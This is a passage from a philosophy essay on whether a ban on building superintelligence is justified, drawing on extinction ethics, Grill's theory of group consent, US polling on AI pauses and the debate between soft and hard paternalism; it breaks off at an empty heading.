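The asymmetry has an odd result when applied to superintelligence. The harm principle would permit a ban on a launch that left future people miserable, since they would be its victims, but a launch that quickly and painlessly killed everyone, after everyone had agreed to the risk, would have no victims. Narveson accepts the underlying point. He holds that a universe with people in it would not be morally better, as such, than one without, and he regards a preference for the first as a matter of taste.

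Parfit rejects the asymmetry. He argues that if it can be bad for someone to come into existence and suffer, even though never existing would not have been better for them, then it can be good for someone to come into existence and flourish. He calls this an existential benefit. He accepts at most that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

Parfit's test case is close to a risk-free version of Bostrom's gamble. Everybody chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival, because so many future people would have had good lives. But he concedes that if those people never exist, none of them will have reason to regret it, so even on his view the lost benefit has no victim.

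### What is wrong with extinction

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Extinction seems different because it leaves no survivors. Philosophers disagree about why this matters, and most of their explanations do not identify a third party.

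The simplest explanation is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the combined wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Extinction is terrible on this view because it prevents a future that could contain a vast number of good lives. A well-known objection is that the view implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives were excellent. The view also gives only an impersonal reason for a ban, because extinction would make the total smaller but the people who never existed would not have lost anything.

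A legislator who acted on that reason would not be a paternalist, because she would not be restricting people for their own good. Nor would she be preventing harm to others, as Mill requires. Supporters could reply that Mill was writing about conduct within a continuing society, and never meant his principle to cover a choice about whether there will be a society at all. This reply is reasonable, but it amends Mill's principle.

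Person-affecting views have the opposite strengths. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes the position that extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist. On this view, people who never exist have no complaint, but people born before the extinction do. If a launch led to extinction only after forty years, more than five billion people would be born before then at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. The catastrophe would kill most of them young, and none of them would have agreed to the launch. So even if everyone alive on the day of the launch consented, there would still be third parties unless extinction followed quickly.

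Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make extinction wrong on this theory: that millions of people would never be born, that rational life and civilisation would disappear, that existing people would suffer pain or death, and that they would suffer psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, since people who never exist cannot reject a principle. On her account, every living person who is unwilling to take the risk has a strong complaint, but in the imagined case everyone who could complain has agreed to it.

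*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges her dismissal of people who will never be born. If merely possible people could have claims, extinction would have more third parties than any other event. But it would be hard to limit such claims, because every couple who used contraception would also face them from the children they might have had.

Beard and Kaczmarek direct the same challenge at Johann Frick, who reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. Fanciullo explains that Frick is thinking of how people value natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. This view explains why extinction would be bad without implying that people should have as many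 happy children as possible. But the reason is again impersonal, like the reason for a law that stops the owner of a medieval chapel from demolishing it. The law protects the chapel, which isn't a person who could have a complaint.

One could argue that humanity itself is the third party. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, notes that people often treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the humans who make it up. But if all its members had agreed, it is hard to see who could complain on its behalf.

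Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what living people value, from medical research to the life of a language or a church, depends on other people carrying it on. Extinction would therefore damage their lives and give them grounds for complaint, including an eighty-year-old who would have little to lose if only life expectancy counted. But the living can waive these complaints. The dead cannot waive theirs, and Parfit mentions wrongs to people after their death as clear cases of wronging someone without making them worse off. Still, the unfinished projects of the dead seem a weak justification for imprisoning anyone.

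### Counting a 10% risk

If a launch has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. On a narrow person-affecting view, those deaths are the whole loss, and if everyone has consented, none of it falls on a third party.

Suppose that humanity would otherwise go on to have another 100 billion people, which would take about 770 years at today's birth rate. The same risk then means an expected loss of ten billion future lives. The total becomes 10.8 billion, about 7% of it from people alive today. On the total view, the risk is more than thirteen times as serious as it is when only people alive today count. For Narveson, the ten billion future lives add nothing, because their loss involves no deaths and nobody suffers it.

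Discounting future lives also changes the comparison. If each life counts for 3% less with every year that passes before it begins, the ten billion count as only about 430 million, fewer than the expected deaths among the living. Parfit thinks such discounting is indefensible, and observes that at 5% a year, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years.

Counting future people doesn't automatically favour a ban, because they would also share in the benefits of success. Suppose a successful launch would make every future life better by some proportion g, without changing how many people there were. Compared with a ban that lasted for ever, the launch would increase the expected total of future wellbeing if

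0.9 × (1 + g) > 1

which means that g must be more than about 11%. A total view that condemns the gamble because of the lives it might prevent must also condemn a permanent ban if the benefits would be larger than that.

### What a ban costs later generations

Opponents can object that a ban binds people who never voted for it and may deprive them of cures and wealth. Wikipedia's article *Human extinction* counts risks that would permanently cripple human progress as existential, and a permanent ban might qualify.

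The non-identity problem weakens this objection as much as it weakens the case against a launch. Most people living under a ban in 2250 would not have existed without it, so by the ordinary test the original ban would not have made them worse off. But they could complain about the legislators of their own time. If a parliament in 2240 kept the ban when it could safely have lifted it, a patient who died in 2250 would be worse off because of that decision.

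The usual reply is that a ban lets the next generation choose differently, while a launch that ended in extinction or lasting loss of control would not. Even the American bill's "permanent" prohibition would be an ordinary statute that a later Congress could repeal, though a constitutional ban could bind successors more firmly. A ban is also harder to sustain, since every generation has to keep it and any one generation could launch.

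In the example above, suppose that fifty years of research under a ban would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Waiting would then save an expected eight billion of the 100 billion future lives. About 6.5 billion people would be born during the wait, and most would still be alive at the end to enjoy any benefits of a successful launch. Nearly all later people would gain from the lower risk and lose nothing from the delay.

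Most of the harm would fall on people alive at the start, many of whom would die before the fifty years were up, too early to benefit from repeal. If they had all wanted the launch, the state would be shortening their lives against their wishes, partly to make it more likely that other people come to exist. This is easy to defend on a total view but very hard on a person-affecting one.

The reply also depends on repeal remaining possible. Researchers might lose the necessary skills, or another catastrophe that superintelligence could have prevented might strike. A worldwide system strong enough to enforce the ban might also be hard to dismantle, and later generations would then inherit it along with the law.

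## When some members of a group agree and others do not

People alive today disagree about superintelligence, so a ban would bind people who oppose it as well as people who support it. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through more modest examples, such as water fluoridation. Many towns add fluoride to the public water supply to prevent tooth decay. Typically most residents approve and a minority objects, but the waterworks can't treat the water for only the houses that want it.

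### The willing majority view

In 1983 Gerald Dworkin concluded that fluoridation is not paternalistic towards the residents who object. He argued that the town acts for the majority, who want to promote their own welfare, and that the minority get the same water only because everyone shares the pipes. Richard Arneson had made a similar argument about laws against duelling in 1980. In 1986 Joel Feinberg argued more generally that a rule isn't paternalistic if most of the people under it approve of it and lawmakers adopt it for their sake and not to force prudence on the rest, though it may still be unfair or unwise. Grill calls this the willing majority view.

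On this view, an AI ban would not be paternalistic if most people wanted it for their own safety and the legislature passed it for them. This would be true even for a dying man who wanted someone to build superintelligence, though he could still say the ban was unfair to him.

Grill rejects this view in an earlier paper, *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (Grill, 2009), mainly because it ignores the liberty of the people who object. Arneson and Feinberg allow that a rule might treat these people unfairly, but neither mentions that it restricts them against their will. On their view, a majority zealous about healthy living could impose a strict regime on everybody, and the loss of liberty would not count against it. Grill quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, who says that for libertarians the minority's autonomy is "a right, not a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim". Similarly,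 under medical ethics, a group of patients can't vote to have one of them operated on without that patient's consent.

The view also relies heavily on lawmakers' intentions. A legislator might support fluoridation to further her career or win a bet, but those motives have no bearing on whether the policy is justified. Grill also thinks a good policymaker should ask how much weight to give the people who consent and the people who don't, a question that makes no sense if the policy's only purpose is to benefit one of those groups.

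The willing majority view is weakest when the majority supports a restriction for the minority's good. Suppose a group consists of As, who hardly ever choose some unhealthy option, and Bs, who choose it often. The Bs oppose a ban because they think it would be bad for them, while the As support it because they think it would be good for the Bs. In Grill's words, the As "join rank with the paternalistic policy-maker", and a million of them would justify the ban no better than a thousand.

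A majority can also have a real but tiny interest of its own in a restriction. Grill imagines a ban on a rare and dangerous drug. The majority welcome the ban because it slightly reduces their already very low risk of coming across the drug. A minority at high risk of addiction oppose it, although it greatly reduces that risk. Under the willing majority view, the ban is not paternalistic, even though nearly all of its benefit goes to people who oppose it.

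### Counting heads

Grill still thinks there are cases in which a policymaker may treat a divided group as if it had agreed. A strict libertarian would deny this. But a person can want to restrict her own options, for example by handing over her car keys before a party, and some restrictions are only available to a whole group at once. If one objector could always block them, nobody else could use them to shape their own lives. So Grill looks for a rule that turns individual consent into group consent. (He keeps this apart from voting, which raises its own questions about legitimacy.)

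Under his simplest rule, a group consents if a large enough fraction of its members do. But enough altruistic As could then always outvote the Bs. The obvious fix is to count only people who consent out of self-interest.

That repair has the odd result that adding supporters of a restriction can end the group's consent to it. Suppose a town of 24 people is considering a ban on gambling, and the required fraction is 70%. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly ever gamble and support it for the sake of the others, and two love gambling and object. Self-interested consenters make up 83% of the town, so the group consents. If five more altruistic supporters move in, the figure falls to 69% and the group no longer consents. If four more objectors move in instead, the figure falls only to 71% and the group still consents.

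The problem with this rule is that it counts an altruist against the ban as much as an objector, because she adds to the total but not to the number counted in favour. Grill's next rule leaves altruists out and compares self-interested consenters only with objectors. He also considers rules that give altruists partial weight, either for group consent, because they agreed, or against it, because the ban restricts them with little benefit to themselves. The table shows the effect of each rule on the gambling town, using a partial weight of one half as an illustration.

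| How to measure consent | Original 24 | Five more altruists | Four more objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consenters, as a share of everybody | 92% | 93% | 79% |
| Self-interested consenters, as a share of everybody | 83% | 69% | 71% |
| Self-interested consenters, compared only with objectors | 91% | 91% | 77% |
| The same, with altruists counting half in favour | 91% | 92% | 78% |
| The same, with altruists counting half against | 87% | 78% | 74% |

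Five altruists do more damage than four objectors only under the second rule. But leaving altruists out altogether also creates a problem. A group of a million altruists, two self-interested consenters and one self-interested objector would count as consenting, but would no longer do so if one of those two consenters objected instead. Altruists can also refuse a restriction that would suit them because they think their neighbours are giving up freedom too lightly. Most people have mixed motives, so Grill suggests dividing each person's consent into an altruistic part and a self-interested part.

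### Counting gains and losses

None of these rules depends on how much anyone stands to gain or lose. Grill shows why that matters by imagining two armies. In each, 81% of the warriors favour a decree for self-interested reasons and 19% oppose it.

In Sparta, the decree promotes training by forbidding people to loiter in a shady courtyard. The 81% spend their afternoons walking in the fields anyway, but they like the spirit of the decree. The 19% can barely tolerate the training, and get through it only because they can meet in the courtyard and share their troubles. In Athens, the decree orders a shady courtyard to be built. The 81% are close to despair for lack of conversation, and the courtyard would matter enormously to them. The 19% wouldn't use it and don't mind that it would make their walk to the fields slightly longer, but they disapprove on principle.

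With a threshold of 80%, both armies count as consenting. Grill thinks a captain could fairly report that the Athenians welcome their decree, but not that the Spartans welcome theirs. Moving the threshold doesn't help. If support in Athens were 79%, the Spartans would count as consenting and the Athenians would not, which is the wrong way round.

He offers two ways to account for the size of the stakes. The first ignores what fraction of the group agrees and asks whether the benefits to the supporters exceed the losses to the objectors. The second keeps a threshold but gives people more weight when they have more at stake. Suppose a trivial interest counts as 1 and a serious one as 10, and an army of 100 has 81 supporters and 19 objectors. In the Spartan case, the objectors have the serious interest, so the weights are 81 for and 190 against, and support is only 30%. In the Athenian case,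 the supporters have the serious interest, so the weights are 810 and 19, and support is 98%. A threshold of 80% would require the benefits to be at least four times the losses, so the second rule protects minorities better than the first.

### How consent drops out

Both rules require a decision about whether to count gross or net effects. A man who welcomes a gambling ban because it will stop his ruinous Friday gambling may also lose his harmless Sunday poker. His gross benefit is the end of the Friday losses, and his net benefit is that minus the loss of the Sunday game. Net figures seem more sensible, but they can be negative. Someone who objects to fluoride may gain more from healthier teeth than she loses from having no choice, even if she disagrees. Her net loss is then negative, so it counts in favour of the policy she opposes.

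Write v for the net effect of a policy on one person, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. A consenter adds v to the benefits, and an objector adds −v to the costs. On the rule without fractions, the group consents if

(sum of v for consenters) > −(sum of v for objectors)

which is the same as

(sum of v for everybody) > 0

At first the sum covers only self-interested members. But once people's interests can count against their own choices, there is no good reason to leave out altruists who choose against their interests, so Grill includes them too. The result is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which it no longer matters who consented, except perhaps indirectly, because a restriction may be worse for somebody who never agreed to it.

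Gross figures prevent this because they never fall below zero, so nobody's gains can count in favour of a policy she rejects. Grill still leans towards net figures, though he leaves the question open. He compares heavy and light smokers who support a cigarette tax to help them cut down, and who would get equal health benefits. Because the heavy smokers would pay much more tax, he thinks the policy is more important to the light smokers. This is a reasonable point about smokers who agree to the tax. But if net figures are also used for objectors, the town can cite a woman's healthier teeth as a reason to overrule her, which is the kind of paternalistic reasoning that a theory of group consent was supposed to avoid.

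### Paternalistic towards some people only

Group consent concerns whether a restriction is justified, but it is easier to decide person by person whether the restriction is paternalistic. A measure is paternalistic towards someone only if it interferes with her, for her benefit, without her consent. Grill gives examples in which one of these conditions is missing for part of the group. If somebody removes the cigarettes from a shared house to protect a heavy smoker, this also interferes with a housemate who smokes occasionally, but not for his own good. Speed limits protect pedestrians who never drive, without interfering with them. Safety rules for chainsaws interfere with and protect every buyer, but most buyers welcome them, so the state acts paternalistically only towards the few libertarians who don't.

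Feinberg considered this approach and thought it made the concept needlessly relative. Grill replies, in effect, that once we know whom a law interferes with, for whose benefit and against whose will, it is unclear what we would learn by also asking whether the law as a whole is paternalistic. He seems to be right. In the chainsaw case, most buyers welcome the rule and a few resent it, so "paternalistic" is a poor summary of the rule.

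An AI ban would affect people in several of these positions. The employees of AI companies who have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill are like the contented chainsaw buyers, because the ban would restrict them with their agreement. A healthy woman who thinks the danger is imaginary is like the libertarian. If the danger is real, the ban would protect her against her will, and imposing it on her for that reason would be paternalistic. The ban would do little to protect a man with six months to live, since he will probably die before any catastrophe. He is like the occasional smoker, who loses something for the sake of the rest of the household. His complaint is serious, but it is mainly about fairness rather than paternalism.

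His daughter might oppose the ban too, even though she would rather wait if she were considering only herself. Grill doubts that interfering with someone for her own good is paternalistic when she objects for reasons unrelated to the interference with her. In his example, a bystander stops two people from daring each other to jump off a cliff, and one of them objects only because she wants to see the other jump. The daughter's motive is much kinder, but her objection is also about someone else.

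### What Americans say about a ban

The most detailed survey of attitudes to banning superintelligence is American. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which also published the Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should, including 30% who chose "never". Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S.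 Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe at 64% too.

Polls from September 2026 found similar results, but the numbers vary with the question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters polled by Bryson Gillette opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) takes its figure from a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, which asked about the bill's pause and ban together.

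Support for stopping AI development is lower when people can choose a milder option. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults chose among four paths for AI companies. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that recruits its panel by random sampling. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, though someone who thinks development is too fast doesn't necessarily want to ban it.

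The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, tested how support for a policy changes with the alternative. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had them choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, though respondents didn't have to give up another policy to agree.

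### Applying the rules

With a threshold of 70%, whether the group in the 2025 survey consents depends on who is counted. If everyone counts, the 64% who would wait or never build fall short. If only people who clearly took a side count, as in Grill's comparison of consenters with objectors, they are 64 out of 80, or 80%, and the group consents to a pause. It still doesn't consent to a permanent ban, because the 34% who would allow superintelligence once it is proven safe presumably agree to a restriction only until then. That leaves 30 out of 80 in favour, or 38%. Some of the 68% who support the American bill could likewise want only its temporary pause.

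Whether a group consents to a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, excluding people who were unsure, 79% preferred the temporary ban to no regulation, but only 24% preferred a ban to standards. A legislature that could have enacted standards can't claim group consent to a ban by citing a poll that offered only a ban or no regulation. Supporters of a ban could reply that nobody yet knows how to write standards that would keep superintelligence under control, so the popular option may not exist. Even if they are right, respondents who chose standards haven't consented to a ban.

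Supporters of a ban can also argue that it protects people from a danger that others impose on them against their will. The harm principle allows such protection whether or not a majority agrees.

The same rules apply to a launch. Grill treats imposing any burden on people as a restriction, and exposing them to a risk of death is a severe one. In the 2025 survey, 16 out of 80, or 20%, supported a launch under current conditions, so a launch fails the test that a pause passes. If launching could kill the people who refuse, the Spartan case suggests that the solid majority Häggström asks for might not be enough, even at 81%.

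### Motives and stakes

To apply Grill's rules, we need to know why people answer as they do, and we can't tell that from the polls. Two thirds of respondents in 2025 rated the potential extinction of humanity as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. A respondent could be thinking of her own death, her children's or a stranger's. Someone else might support a ban because he thinks other people would become lazy and dependent if machines did everything for them. His support resembles that of the altruistic As, and shouldn't count for as much.

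On Bostrom's model, old people should be in more of a hurry to build than young people, but Bryson Gillette found the reverse. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of those who wanted to wait or never build, while people under 35 made up 39% of those who wanted to go ahead. Perhaps many older supporters of a pause are thinking of their grandchildren, in which case some of the consent is altruistic. Or they may simply distrust the technology more, or not expect it to cure anything. A pollster could find out more by asking whether people would still want the ban if only their own lives were at stake.

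People can also want the same restriction but fear different dangers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many who support a pause may mainly fear criminals or governments, and a ban aimed at systems that escape control would give them only part of what they want.

The polls give even less information about how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the 2025 survey, supporters of waiting outnumbered supporters of going ahead by four to one. If a ban benefits each supporter by b on average and harms each opponent by c, the total benefit exceeds the total harm as long as c is less than 4b. Under Grill's weighted count with a 70% threshold, c must be below about 1.7b.

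Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A ban saves four expected years for a supporter with forty years left. But a patient with one year left, who would have forty instead if the launch succeeded and led to a cure, loses 35 expected years under the ban, nearly nine times what the supporter gains. If every opponent were in her position, their losses would outweigh the supporters' gains. Opponents' ages suggest that most of them are not dying, but a poll that gives each person one answer can't distinguish her from someone who opposes the ban because they like new technology.

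These figures are gross, because they leave out the supporter's own chance of a longer life after a successful launch. Net figures would include it. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, a launch with a 10% risk gives the average person 1,260 expected years of life instead of 40. A ban would therefore be a huge net loss for almost everybody, and on the pure cost-benefit rule the group would count as refusing a ban even if every member had asked for it. Measuring benefits by what people themselves prefer would avoid this, and Grill leaves that option open. Otherwise, the rule would allow a company to launch against the wishes of the whole population and claim their consent, which is a strong reason to prefer gross figures here.

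### Whether an answer to a pollster is consent

Consent in Grill's sense is informed and intentional, but a survey respondent may never have thought about superintelligence before reading a paragraph about it. The 2025 survey tested people's knowledge of current AI. Of the high scorers, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers, so better information might well increase support for a ban. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than most to support unrestricted development. They may know something the test didn't measure, or they may overrate their knowledge.

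### People outside the polls

These questions were put only to adults in the United States, who are a few percent of the people superintelligence could kill or cure. International surveys mostly cover other questions. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, in which general attitudes to AI divided by geography. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries. In many of those countries, the share of people who think AI products and services do more good than harm rose between 2022 and 2025. Someone can hold that view and still want to ban superintelligence, so the trend says little about how those countries would divide on a ban.

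A survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, found that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, June 2026). The survey did not include China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and some of its leading AI companies. A worldwide ban would need Chinese cooperation, and Americans can't consent to one on behalf of people in China, whatever they have told pollsters.

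## Soft and hard paternalism toward a society

One reason to stop people who would gamble on superintelligence is the danger to third parties. Another is their own good, but soft and hard paternalists disagree about when that justifies stopping them. Their disagreement is clearest in an imaginary society where everybody wants to go ahead, because there would be no unwilling people for a ban to protect.

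### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. This hardly infringes his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires, "and he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Others should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

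In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so his rescuer can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him until she could find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe. If he knew and wanted to cross anyway, even to kill himself, she would have to release him, but a hard paternalist might still hold him.

Thaddeus Mason Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, considers soft paternalism morally uncontroversial because it stops only conduct that a person has not really chosen. He warns that writers who don't specify whether they mean soft or hard paternalism may endorse a restriction thinking it is soft when it is hard. This mistake would be easy to make about superintelligence, because a restriction meant to last only until a society understands the danger looks the same at first as a permanent one.

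Mill argues that if a bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, we may only warn the person about to cross it. Superintelligence is a similar case, because nobody has established that it would be fatal. But warning a whole society about something this complicated takes years, and a company could launch a superintelligence in the meantime. Stopping the launch long enough to give the warning is therefore in the spirit of Mill's example.

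### What makes a choice voluntary

Joel Feinberg, the leading defender of the soft view, gave a detailed account of voluntary choice, which Arneson summarises in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A choice isn't fully voluntary if the person is under coercion or duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, reasons badly, is too emotional to think clearly, or hasn't considered the matter carefully. The person must also be competent, which a very drunk person temporarily isn't. Since few choices pass every test, Feinberg asks only whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he sets a higher bar the larger and more irreversible the possible harm is. A society deciding whether to risk extinction would therefore face the highest bar.

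Information is the most obvious difficulty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has said as high as 20%. Others in the field think the danger is negligible, and there is no record of past launches to check these numbers against.

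Expert disagreement doesn't by itself make a choice uninformed. A volunteer in a drug's first trial can consent while knowing that the doctors are unsure what it will do. Consent is damaged more by false beliefs, such as that somebody already knows how to control superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" for this, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Many people probably don't know that, and the 2025 American survey suggests that some of them might change their minds if they learned more.

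People also get much of their information from companies that profit if they consent. Mill sees "considerable force" in the argument that a state may shield people from persuaders with a financial interest, but he won't decide whether it justifies punishing the keeper of a gambling house but not the gambler. He concludes that liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justifies restrictions on them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a similar worry from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that trillions of dollars a year will tempt leaders to play down the risks of AI.

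Competence is harder to judge in a society than in a person. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it, which sounds like Mill's state of excitement. But anybody who loses a vote could say that the majority was overexcited. A safer test is whether a society's institutions can take in evidence, hear objections and correct mistakes. They may get worse at this. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If he is right, a society should decide whether to restrict AI before it depends on systems it can't follow.

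The last condition is freedom from pressure. Companies fear losing to competitors, and governments fear losing to enemies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes countries as having a growing stake in the most capable systems. A country that builds superintelligence only because a rival is building it has not shown that it wants superintelligence, just as a man who runs onto the bridge to escape a pursuer has not shown that he wants to cross. Closing the bridge would leave the man with his pursuer, and restraining only one country would likewise leave it exposed to its rival, so if pressure makes the choice involuntary, the remedy is to restrain both sides.

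Arneson objects to this whole exercise. Feinberg models a person's authority over himself on a nation's sovereignty, but a nation's right to run its affairs includes the right to act on "dreams and delusions", as long as it respects the rights of other nations. Nobody thinks that a country loses this right when its decisions are badly informed. This is a strong reason for foreigners not to appoint themselves judges of a society's choices, but a weaker objection to a parliament that insists on an inquiry before its own country takes an irreversible step.

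### Using AI and agreeing to superintelligence

An AI company might argue that the public has already consented by using its products. Mill gives the general idea some support, since he treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". But someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has given evidence only that they find the chatbot acceptable. Similarly, people who buy airline tickets don't agree to let the airline test an experimental aircraft over their town, even if their fares fund the test.

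A customer might know that her subscription funds the development of superintelligence and not mind. Even then, it would be odd to count her payment as consent to the risk, because she would face the same risk if she cancelled and the company built the system anyway. Some people also use AI because their employer requires it, so they haven't freely chosen even the product.

### A pause until people understand the risk

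A pause that lasts until people understand the risk fits soft paternalism. Suppose a woman would accept up to a 15% chance of death for the benefits of superintelligence. Half of the experts put the risk at 1% and the other half at 25%. She can't tell which half is right, so she treats the risk as 13% and supports a launch. If five years of research would show which half is right, there is an even chance that it would reveal a risk she considers too high. Making her wait for the research would let her apply her own 15% limit to better information.

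But a temporary restriction isn't necessarily soft. If the woman has two years to live, she can't wait five, and she may prefer to gamble on what experts know now. Once she has understood her situation and decided, holding her back for her own good is hard paternalism. A permanent ban on a whole society of informed and willing people would be hard paternalism towards all of them.

Whether a prohibition is soft or hard also depends on when it would end. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus that development will be safe, whereas the soft view requires only that people understand how dangerous it is. Suppose scientists agreed that the risk of extinction was 5%, everybody knew this, and everybody still wanted to go ahead. Few scientists would call that safe, so the prohibition would continue, but it would now need a hard paternalist justification because everybody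 already understood the risk. A soft pause would end once experts agreed on roughly how large the risk was and the public understood it.

The experts may never agree, and a pause meant to last until they do would then become a ban that nobody voted for. Police can reasonably hold the man at the bridge while engineers inspect it. But if half the engineers still expect it to collapse after ten years of inspections, the most useful thing to tell him is that they are split, and a soft paternalist would have to tell him that and let him decide whether to cross.

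A soft paternalist could reply that when the stakes are this high, a choice that rests on unresolved disagreement isn't informed enough. Feinberg's standard, which rises with the stakes, gives her some room to argue this. But Arneson points out that she can't raise the standard very far without making the soft view trivial, and a standard that no society could meet would amount to a ban.

A better design would give the pause a second way to end. Lawmakers could review it every five years and renew it only if research was still narrowing the disagreement. If estimates that once ran from 1% to 25% now ran from 5% to 15%, people would be learning something during the pause. If the estimates hadn't changed in a decade, the soft case for the pause would no longer hold. But researchers may learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, as Bostrom expects. The pause itself might then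 keep the estimates from changing, and lawmakers would have to decide whether researchers could safely study more advanced systems under supervision.

### The case for overriding an informed choice

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people are irrational so often, and so predictably, that their choices defeat their own goals. Drivers, for example, may put present convenience ahead of future safety. She concludes that in many cases a government would help people achieve their goals by stopping them from acting on their decisions.

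Conly's argument works best where people repeatedly make the same mistake and researchers can measure the results. No society has ever chosen whether to build superintelligence, so there is no record of societies regretting their choice. The argument gives a reason to distrust a society's choice, but it doesn't show which choice is mistaken, because people could err in either direction. They may underrate a catastrophe that has never happened, or they may focus on a dramatic disaster and overlook the deaths from disease that faster research could prevent.

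Arneson argues instead from the size of the loss. In his example, a man is falling from a tall building, and someone shoots him for target practice two seconds before he hits the ground. The shot violates the man's right not to be killed, but he loses almost nothing by it. Since the same right can protect large interests or tiny ones, Arneson thinks it is fanatical to hold that a right against paternalism can never be overridden. A seat belt law intrudes far less than a theocracy that dictates how to live. If a restriction is slight and the good it protects is enormous, he would impose it even on someone who had chosen freely.

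For most people, a ban on one technology is a fairly minor restriction, while extinction is as large and permanent a loss as they could suffer. Arneson's argument is therefore a good reason to override a healthy woman who would take the risk out of curiosity. It is a much weaker reason to override a dying patient, because the ban may remove the patient's only chance of survival.

Another of Arneson's examples is a young man who decides to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as losing a rabbit he had hoped to adopt, even though he knows he would soon get over it. Feinberg's position protects his choice if it is voluntary enough, but Arneson thinks others may stop him, because he is throwing away a precious opportunity for a frivolous reason. Arneson does not think the same of a person who chooses to die because of severe and incurable pain. A society would resemble the young man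 if it gambled with extinction out of boredom, but not if it did so to cure a terrible disease.

Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes a form of interference that is easier to defend. A man paralysed in a riding accident asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had said that his family mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Doctors who refuse are holding him to his own deeper values rather than theirs. One could similarly argue that a launch would betray what a society cares about most, such as its children. But a society's members differ in their deepest values, and an official who claimed to speak for its true self could attribute almost anything to it.

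### The case against

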